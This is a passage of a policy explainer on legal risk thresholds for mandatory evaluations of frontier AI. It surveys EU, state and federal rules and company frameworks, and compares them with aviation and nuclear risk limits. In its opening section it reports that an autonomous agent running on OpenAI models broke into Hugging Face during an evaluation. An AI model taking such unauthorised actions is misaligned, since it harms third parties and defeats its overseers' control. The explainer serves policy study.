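# Setting a risk threshold for mandatory AI safety evaluations: the research and funding needed first

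## What a risk threshold is, and what current rules use instead

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, stated as the likelihood and severity of a harm. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used such limits for decades. No AI law in the United States or the European Union contains one, although governments and AI companies have discussed the idea since at least 2023.

Under the proposal, someone tests an AI model before its developer releases it, estimates how much harm it could do, and compares the estimate with a number set in law. If the estimate is above that number, the developer must make the model safer before releasing it. These tests, called safety evaluations, examine what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, and their results serve as evidence about risk. For example, testers might give a model a series of computer systems to break into and record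 how many it manages.

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when an autonomous agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations and involved an unreleased model. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that by early December the leading proposals in the U.S. Congress included federal safety standards and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas could pass.

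### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a risk threshold must specify both. The likelihood might be a probability per year, and the severity might be a number of deaths, a sum of money, or an event such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. For example, a rule could prohibit an AI system from raising the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. American aviation regulators have set a numerical threshold under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

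Rules for AI mostly use two other kinds of limit. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must take extra safety measures, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Current laws and bills set this threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

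Compute is the easiest of these quantities to measure. A developer can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run, and can forecast it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute is linked to risk only through capability. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they escape control. Both relationships hold only roughly, which is why Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk.

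Capability is a better proxy but harder to measure, since testers have to design tasks and get the model to do its best at them. It still leaves out much of what determines harm: how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well their targets have prepared. A capability threshold that ignores these factors can be too strict, because defenses may stop an attack that the model makes possible in theory. Thresholds for different abilities can also correspond to quite different levels of risk without anyone noticing. If a company sets one threshold for persuasive skill and another for the ability to work autonomously, the two descriptions don't show which restriction protects more people.

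Risk is what the public bears, and measuring it in a common unit such as expected deaths per year allows cyberattacks to be compared with biological weapons. It is also the hardest quantity to estimate. A regulator can use a risk threshold without estimating every model's risk by working backward from the threshold. The regulator sets the acceptable risk, and analysts build a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, with a number attached to each step. They use it to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers then need to measure only the capability. Koessler and colleagues favor this indirect use for now. It still requires a limit on acceptable risk and a number for each step in the risk model.

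### The proposal as a test

A mandatory threshold would need a yes-or-no answer for each model. Write *m* for the model and *c* for its release condition, meaning how the developer makes it available: internally, to vetted users, to the public, or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The model passes if

$$U(m, c) < T$$

where *T* is the legal limit and *U* is the upper estimate of the risk, for instance the value that the analysts think the true risk has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

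If the regulator measures risk as expected harm, the quantity to estimate is

$$R(m, c) = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

Here each *i* is a way in which the model could contribute to harm, *p* is its probability in a given year and *h* is the size of the harm. In an invented example, the limit is 20 expected deaths a year and the only scenario is an attack that would kill 100 people. For a public release, analysts put the probability of the attack at 5% a year but cannot rule out 30%. The central estimate is 5 expected deaths, which is below the limit, but the upper estimate is 30, so the model fails. If the developer restricts the same model to vetted users and the upper probability falls to 4%, the upper estimate is 4 expected deaths and the model passes. Better evidence could also change the result. If further research had narrowed the range for public release to between 3% and 10%, the upper estimate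 would have been 10 expected deaths, and the developer could have released the model to everyone.

*T* can take forms other than expected harm. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to 10 expected deaths, but many people would consider the second worse. A regulator who agrees can set several limits, with a lower permitted probability for each larger number of deaths. Regulators in other industries who set limits on fatalities usually do this.

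Running the test takes four pieces of knowledge:

- **The limit.** Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for what AI models offer. They also have to decide whether *T* covers all harm in which a model plays a part or only its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it.
- **The route from score to harm.** An evaluation produces a result such as the share of hacking tasks a model completed. Nobody can compare that share with a limit in deaths or dollars until a risk model connects the two.
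- **The accuracy of the score.** Testers may fail to bring out a model's best performance, or the tasks may differ too much from what an attacker would do. Uncertainty of this kind widens the range and pushes *U* up.
- **The models covered.** A limit on public releases does nothing about a model that its developer uses only in-house. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, has this gap. It covers systems that an operator offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach started in a test of an unreleased model.

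### What existing laws and bills fix

The European Union has come closest to this test in structure. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk," and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to these models and makes evaluations part of every stage of a model's life. Under Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must specify criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether their model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using it. The criteria are risk tiers, which must be measurable, based on model capabilities and set before the decision they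 govern, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the tiers must include safety margins.

The Code leaves *T* open, so each provider decides what level of risk is acceptable. A provider may include risk estimates in its tiers, but capability thresholds alone are enough to comply. CSET still sees some value in this arrangement, because a company that has written down its criteria cannot quietly relax them just before a launch. But the Code does not hold companies to the same limit, so a lenient company can comply as fully as a strict one. The duties began to apply in August 2025. Enforcement began a year later for new models and starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market in August 2025, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code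 of Practice*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, a document describing how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. The statute (as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than 1 billion dollars in damage. It does not require developers to keep that risk below any level. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to 1 million dollars per violation, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers'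 Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to a pass-or-fail rule. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of 1 billion dollars in damage. The word "unreasonable" at least implied a limit, though a court would have had to decide where it lay. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. The amending text from the New York State Senate begins its description of "catastrophic risk" with the same words as SB 53 and sets out duties of transparency, reporting and disclosure. The act is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to Future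 of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The federal bill that would go furthest in making evaluation compulsory is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Congress has not passed it. Before deploying a model above 10^26 operations, developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would collect data on the likelihood of harmful incidents, including loss of control and the use of models as weapons, and the department would then recommend a permanent scheme to Congress. The bill would therefore fund some of the evidence that goes into *U* and postpone the choice of *T*.

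The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has attracted more attention this year. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties depend on company size. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a government-licensed verification organization to judge whether they have achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation."

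The bill's definition of that phrase mentions probability, which makes it more precise than California's law on this point. Mitigation is acceptable if the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. But the definition sets no limit on the risk, so a model with a high risk of catastrophe would pass if its benefits were larger still. The bill also gives no method for weighing the two. Each verification organization would propose its own benchmarks and metrics for the government to approve, and two organizations could reach different verdicts on the same model. Developers would have to identify "risk thresholds," which the bill describes as a means of assessing whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, those are capability thresholds.

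The bill does give the government one way to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk," defined as a present or impending one. This definition addresses timing but not how probable a catastrophe has to be before the government may act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding, and defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of state rules the bill would displace.

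The FRONTIER Act's prospects changed in November 2026, when Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Since the election, Trahan has been reworking the bill and may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan released an outline on November 19, but a week later Broadband Breakfast had found no bill text. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Any bill that this Congress does not pass by early January will have to be reintroduced in the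 next one.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The agencies were also to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model," as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. This is a capability threshold chosen by the government, which none of the laws and bills above contains. Crossing it has few consequences. A company may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early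 government access* (2026). The order disclaims any authority to require licenses or permits, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety audits.

### Severity without probability

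California's law and the FRONTIER Act both use the figures of 50 casualties or 1 billion dollars, which specify how severe a catastrophe is without limiting how likely it can be. If one model has a one-in-ten chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 51 people, and another has a one-in-ten-million chance, the expected deaths per year are about five for the first and five millionths of one for the second. Both models could cause a catastrophe of the statutory size, so the figure of 50 doesn't distinguish them.

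The statutes address likelihood only vaguely, by requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material." This arguably makes them qualitative risk thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues accept can exist but found to be very uncommon in regulation. An analyst cannot compare an estimate with the word "material," which might mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million and specifies no period of time. It is also unclear whether each model's risk counts separately. If 50 models each carry an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is close to 5%.

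The definitions also require the harm to arise from a single incident. If criminals used a model for 20,000 separate ransomware attacks that cost $100,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the statutory figure, but no single attack would come close to it. A limit on expected annual harm would count all the attacks.

The figures are still useful for defining which harms developers must plan for and report on, which requires only a severity level. The FRONTIER Act also limits these harms to those a model adds, by excluding assistance and information already available from public sources. But a developer can meet every duty attached to these definitions without anyone having set an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

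### What companies have promised

The laws refer regulators to each developer's own framework, so in practice they allow whatever risk that framework allows. The frameworks go back to a pledge that sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that others joined later. The companies promised to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Governments at the summit declared that they intended to identify such thresholds too. The pledge allowed companies to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use a model, and they overwhelmingly chose capabilities. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, count twelve companies that have published frameworks and six that made the pledge but have not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

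A typical framework is a set of if-then rules. It lists two to four areas of danger, usually including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and describes levels of ability in each. A model that reaches a level triggers measures such as tighter security around its weights or filters on what it will answer. OpenAI has the most exact of these descriptions. A model reaches one of its levels for AI self-improvement by delivering a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. This is a number that somebody could check, but it measures the speed of research, not the probability of harm.

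Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. An imaginary company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The results were worse for setting a risk tolerance, their term for the maximum risk a company will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. The top three earned their points mainly for describing the harm they want to avoid. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes for each area of danger, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gives a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but nothing comparable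 for loss of control. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a financial threshold at least a hundred times higher than California's. None of the three gives a probability. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define "heightened risk" or "severe harm".

The percentages deserve some caution, partly because SaferAI took its criteria from an earlier framework that one of the same researchers had helped to write. Under that framework, companies should state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, so companies that had organized their thinking differently were bound to score badly. SaferAI also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, to write its framework. The scores reflect published commitments, not what happens inside the companies, and Anthropic's score is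 based on a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The totals also depend on how the researchers weighted the criteria. The finding that no framework combined a severity with a probability is more reliable, because it depends only on what the documents contain. The researchers also found no company that explained how it had arrived at its tolerance, and almost none that committed to seeking outside advice on it.

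Some frameworks allow developers to lower their safeguards. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic reserved the right to do so if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without the required safeguards, reasoning that its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision. This reasoning is sound for a single decision by one company, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, and the total risk can keep rising while each company stays within its own rules.

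## How aviation and nuclear regulators arrived at their numbers

Writers on AI risk thresholds often cite aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. British officials derived it from only three round numbers while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Their reasoning appears in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues to aircraft manufacturers.

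### One failure in a billion flight hours

In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them, and reasoned that systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. During Concorde's certification, officials found that analyzing every hazard to check this total was too laborious. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, such as a complete loss of flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

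$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The accident rate was the only one of the three inputs that officials could have taken from records, and they rounded it to a power of ten. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was a working assumption. Officials also made a value judgment by treating the safety of existing aircraft as the minimum for a new one.

The result is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate. If an aircraft had 300 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the British intended. The FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit, which allows for about this much error.

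In its first guidance on numerical methods, the American regulator, the FAA (1982), explained that it was taking them up because aircraft systems had become so complex that engineers could not always judge the effects of a failure from tests and historical data. It adopted the British figures and has kept them. It now justifies them on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, evidence the British did not have when they chose the figures.

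No test program could run for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. If a system has three channels that each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. But a mechanic who makes the same mistake on all three can disable them together, so manufacturers have to look for such common causes separately.

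The FAA does not rely on the calculation alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable," and the figure of one in a billion appears only in the guidance. Meeting that figure is evidence for approving a design, but it may not be enough. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculation to the contrary is not sufficient to rule it out.

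### From the Reactor Safety Study to the safety goals

American nuclear regulators had no accident rate to start from. The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw reactors until 1975, asked designers to list the accidents they considered credible and to build in protection against each. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the Commission's successor, describes several failed attempts to estimate the probability of an accident. General Electric tried in 1953 to calculate the probability of a disaster at the weapons reactors it ran, and gave up within a year. For a study published in 1957, the Commission consulted experts who refused to name a probability because doing so would suggest that one could be known. In the 1960s a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year, but the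 Commission didn't publish the work.

The Atomic Energy Commission tried again in 1972 under pressure from Congress. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new study, and Saul Levine of the Commission ran it from day to day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, published the final report, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in October 1975. According to the report, the study took three years, involved 60 people plus consultants, and required 70 person-years of work and about $4 million, though a later NRC history gives the cost as $3 million.

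About 50 commercial plants were operating in the United States, and reactors of the kind under study had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melting. That record could not show that meltdowns were rare enough, since reactors that averaged one meltdown every 1,000 reactor-years would probably get through 200 without a meltdown. Rasmussen's team therefore estimated the risk with fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts give each failure a probability and combine the probabilities. The team analyzed two reactors in detail and applied the results to the 100 plants expected by about 1980.

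The Reactor Safety Study put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion a year, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. It said its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and its casualty figures by a factor of four. It left the judgment of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society."

Critics attacked the study at once, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), endorsed the method but not the stated precision. According to an NRC summary, the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the error bounds were in general "greatly understated." In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer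 Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were. His group also found that Rasmussen's team had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and had been too optimistic about evacuation.

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks mattered more than engineers had thought, a success for the method. But as Bartel notes, the team had not identified the sequence that occurred, in which operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed.

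Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* later concluded that Rasmussen's study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. A larger NRC study in 1990, which drew on 15 more years of data, also found plants safer than Rasmussen's team had. A regulator who had compared Rasmussen's upper estimate with a legal limit in 1975 would have relied on the study's error bars, which its reviewers trusted least.

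After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain how safe it thought reactors had to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes what followed. The agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, proposed a first set of numbers in 1980. The NRC published a draft in 1982 and began a two-year trial of a revised version in 1983, during which it forbade its staff to use the goals in licensing decisions. It adopted the final goals in August 1986.

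The final policy states two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual, and their risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives are used to judge whether a plant meets these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

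The Reactor Safety Study put an American's chance of dying in an accident of any kind in 1969 at about one in 1,600. The first objective limits the risk to one-tenth of one percent of that, or about one in 1.6 million a year. The calculation doesn't depend on how dangerous reactors are. The NRC could take the accident rate from national statistics and had to choose only the fraction. It considered that fraction low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern, but conceded that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

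Engineers cannot design a pump to meet a limit on cancer deaths, so the advisory committee suggested in 1987 that the NRC derive targets for the plant itself. A large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. As lower-level targets, the committee proposed a core-melt frequency of less than one in 10,000 per reactor-year and less than a one-in-ten chance that a melted core leads to a large release. Together, these two limits allow a large release about once in 100,000 reactor-years, so a plant could meet both and still miss the release target by a factor of ten. Anyone deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold would have to check for similar inconsistencies.

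The committee also advised the NRC to use the goals to judge its regulations, not to make decisions about particular plants, and the commissioners supported its recommendations. The policy never became a regulation, but according to an NRC staff paper, it influenced how the agency decided whether to require improvements to existing plants. Probabilistic methods spread slowly. The NRC did not issue a rule on the loss of all alternating-current power, a danger that Rasmussen's team had identified, until 1988. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, and in 1998 it issued a guide to using it for changes at individual plants. Routine regulatory use came 20 to 23 years after the first full study. The delay had political as well as scientific causes, including the damage that the overconfident summary did to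 the method's reputation.

### Limits with more than one number

According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Based on the American figures for 1969, the upper limit roughly equals the yearly risk of dying in a fall, and the lower limit is about twice the yearly risk of being killed by lightning.

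Between the two limits, the operator has to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British safety law this means taking every available precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Suppose a plant's nearest neighbor has a one-in-50,000 chance each year of dying in an accident there. If a second backup generator would halve that risk at modest cost, the operator must install it. If the only remaining improvement would cost hundreds of millions of pounds and barely change the risk, the operator may decline to make it. If the neighbor's risk were one in 5,000, it would be above the upper limit, and the operator would have to reduce it regardless of cost.

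The American advisory committee's 1980 proposal had a similar structure, with an upper limit, a lower goal and a test of cost-effectiveness, but the NRC's final goals use a single level of risk. Two limits suit uncertain estimates better. If the central estimate lies well inside the middle band, a modest error doesn't turn a pass into a failure, because the operator has the same duty throughout the band. But the band is only a factor of 100 wide. Rasmussen's team stated a range of a factor of five either way for its probabilities, which would fit inside the band. With a range 13 times wider, the same plant could be broadly acceptable at one end of the estimate and unacceptable at the other.

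Another kind of limit varies with the size of the accident. Rasmussen's team presented its results as frequency-against-fatalities curves, which show how often to expect an accident that kills at least a given number of people. The curve for 100 nuclear plants lay far below those for fires, dam failures and air crashes, and the team concluded that non-nuclear accidents and disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. Regulators can draw a limit on the same graph and require the whole curve to stay below it. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority had proposed a similar limit in 1967, which measured the size of an accident by the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of the number of deaths.

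Such a limit can take the form

$$F(N) \leq \frac{k}{N^{a}}$$

where *F* is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people, *k* sets how strict the limit is, and *a* sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger. Suppose the limit allows accidents with at least 100 deaths once in 10,000 years. If *a* is 1, it allows accidents with at least 10,000 deaths once in a million years, a hundredth as often. If *a* is 2, it allows them only once in 100 million years. A regulator who thinks one large disaster is worse than many small accidents with the same total deaths will choose a value above 1. Aviation has a stepped version. Each step up in severity, from "major" to "hazardous" to "catastrophic," lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100.

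Regulators cannot derive these values from engineering. In the early 1980s, two specialists at General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed two alternative limits for an accident expected once in 10,000 reactor-years. One would have allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other 0.1, according to the NRC history. The limits differed by a factor of 1,000 because they reflected different policies toward nuclear risk.

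### How far the analogy with AI holds

Aircraft and reactors have narrow purposes, so engineers can list most of what might go wrong with them. British regulators could plausibly assume that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. By contrast, people use general-purpose AI models for tasks that the developers never considered, so a list of the ways a model might contribute to harm has no obvious end. At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI specialists and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the organizers, participants said that this generality makes it hard to set similar thresholds for AI, as do the novelty of the systems, their constant change and the shortage of data on past incidents.

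Aviation and nuclear engineers could also measure how often parts such as pumps, valves and switches fail, because these failures are fairly common. They used fault trees to combine those rates into an estimated probability for an accident that had never happened. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network. Running more copies of a model does not provide independent backups either, because every copy has the same flaws. A prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably defeat the others', much as a single maintenance error can disable two identical pumps.

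Slow changes in reactor design also helped. Nearly all American commercial reactors of the 1970s were one of two water-cooled types, yet reviewers still criticized Rasmussen's team for generalizing from two plants. Fifteen years later, analysts could study much the same kind of plant with far more data. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, so a careful estimate may describe a model that few people still use by the time it is finished.

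Deliberate misuse is the hardest part of AI risk to fit into these methods. Suppose a model has two safeguards and each misses one dangerous request in 1,000. If the misses were independent and requests arrived at random, both safeguards would fail about once in a million requests. But an attacker who finds wording that gets past both can use it every time, so the calculation is a poor measure of the risk. Nuclear regulators had the same problem with sabotage. In 1983 the NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and promised to keep that risk very low by other means.

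The FAA has made similar exceptions where no adversary is involved. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to determine their probability. Manufacturers must instead provide particular design features or show that the equipment is reliable. An AI regulator could likewise set a numerical limit for harms whose probability analysts can estimate and require safeguards for the rest.

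The nuclear numbers are also hard to apply to AI because the exposed populations differ in size. The NRC's objective for prompt deaths covers an average person living within a mile of a plant. If everyone in the United States faced the one-in-1.6-million risk worked out above, about 200 people would be expected to die each year. A widely used AI model could plausibly contribute to harm anywhere in the country, so a standard that seems strict for a plant's neighbors could be rather permissive for AI.

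Some participants at the summit replied that nuclear power was also new when regulators began discussing thresholds. The history largely supports them. Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count, so it relied on models and expert judgment, and many nuclear specialists thought the data were too poor for the attempt. Stephen Hanauer, the official who recruited Rasmussen, had doubted that probability methods were ready. When Rasmussen warned him that the results might be inaccurate, Hanauer answered that they might have to learn by trying. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* concludes that the attempt succeeded, but warns that success, which followed decades of failed attempts, was less certain than it looks in hindsight.

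This reply is convincing about the lack of accident data but less so about the lack of component data. Reactor analysts had some failure data, though it was incomplete, and they largely understood the physics of their machines. AI analysts are in a comparable position only for some risks. Cybercrime already happens often enough to study, but there is much less experience of AI systems acting autonomously in harmful ways, so the nuclear precedent is a better guide to cybercrime than to autonomous harm.

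The precedent also gives only limited support to a strict pass-or-fail rule, because neither American regulator decides on a number alone. The FAA treats its figure as one part of the evidence for a design. The NRC stated in 1986 that it did not intend its safety goals to be the sole basis for licensing, and it kept its existing engineering requirements in force. Britain's upper limit is closer to the proposed threshold for AI, since a risk above it is unacceptable. But the operator of a plant below the limit must still show that it has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, until the plant's risk is 100 times lower than the limit.

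## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Research cannot establish how many deaths to allow, though it can estimate how many a model might cause, what preventing them would cost and how much risk people say they would tolerate. Even the American nuclear safety goals, which start from accident statistics, depend on a fraction that the commissioners had to choose.

The same division appears in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which calculates how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up to avoid human extinction caused by AI. Under one set of assumptions, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth at least 70% of yearly consumption. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the planner would either not build the technology or give up almost everything to make it safe. If extinction would come only after a century, the amount also depends heavily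 on how much the planner discounts the future. Economists can observe how people discount their own futures, but they can't determine by experiment how much weight a government ought to give people not yet born.

Participants in the discussion of thresholds at the 2025 AI Action Summit acknowledged that any threshold contains value judgments of this kind and that a numerical probability can hide them.

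### What a single number leaves open

A law that limited the harm from AI to 20 expected deaths a year would miss most of the damage from cybercrime, which is mainly financial. A limit in dollars would cover both deaths and financial losses, but only if the regulator put a price on a life. California's law counts either 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe, which implies about $20 million per casualty if the two are equally serious. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, implies closer to $100 million per casualty.

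The period a risk limit covers matters as much as its unit. Aviation's limit applies to each flight hour, so the number of accidents it permits grows with traffic. If an AI rule allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of serious harm per conversation, a service with a billion conversations a day could cause one serious harm a day on average and still comply. If the limit instead covered each model's lifetime, a developer that replaced its model every six months would get two allowances a year. A model with downloadable weights might also never reach the end of its lifetime.

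Regulators in other fields also distinguish between individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, and societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines both. A model can be acceptable by one measure and unacceptable by the other. For example, a model might create a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. Spread over eight billion people, the individual risk is one in eight million a year, well below the level that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable, but few governments would accept the societal risk.

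A related problem with limiting expected harm is that a very unlikely catastrophe can account for nearly all of the total. A one-in-100-million yearly chance of a billion deaths contributes 10 expected deaths a year. Analysts could easily underestimate that chance by a factor of 10, in which case the true figure would be 100. A separate limit on the probability of extreme losses at least makes this part of the estimate visible. Koessler and colleagues note that Dutch regulators go further by reducing the permitted frequency of an accident with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 10 times as many people must be 100 times rarer.

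A regulator must also decide whether to count deaths worldwide or only those in its own country, and how directly a model must contribute to a death for it to count.

### Dividing a total among models

Small risks add up over time as well as across models. Suppose 50 models are in use, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.5% in any one year, and over 20 years it rises to

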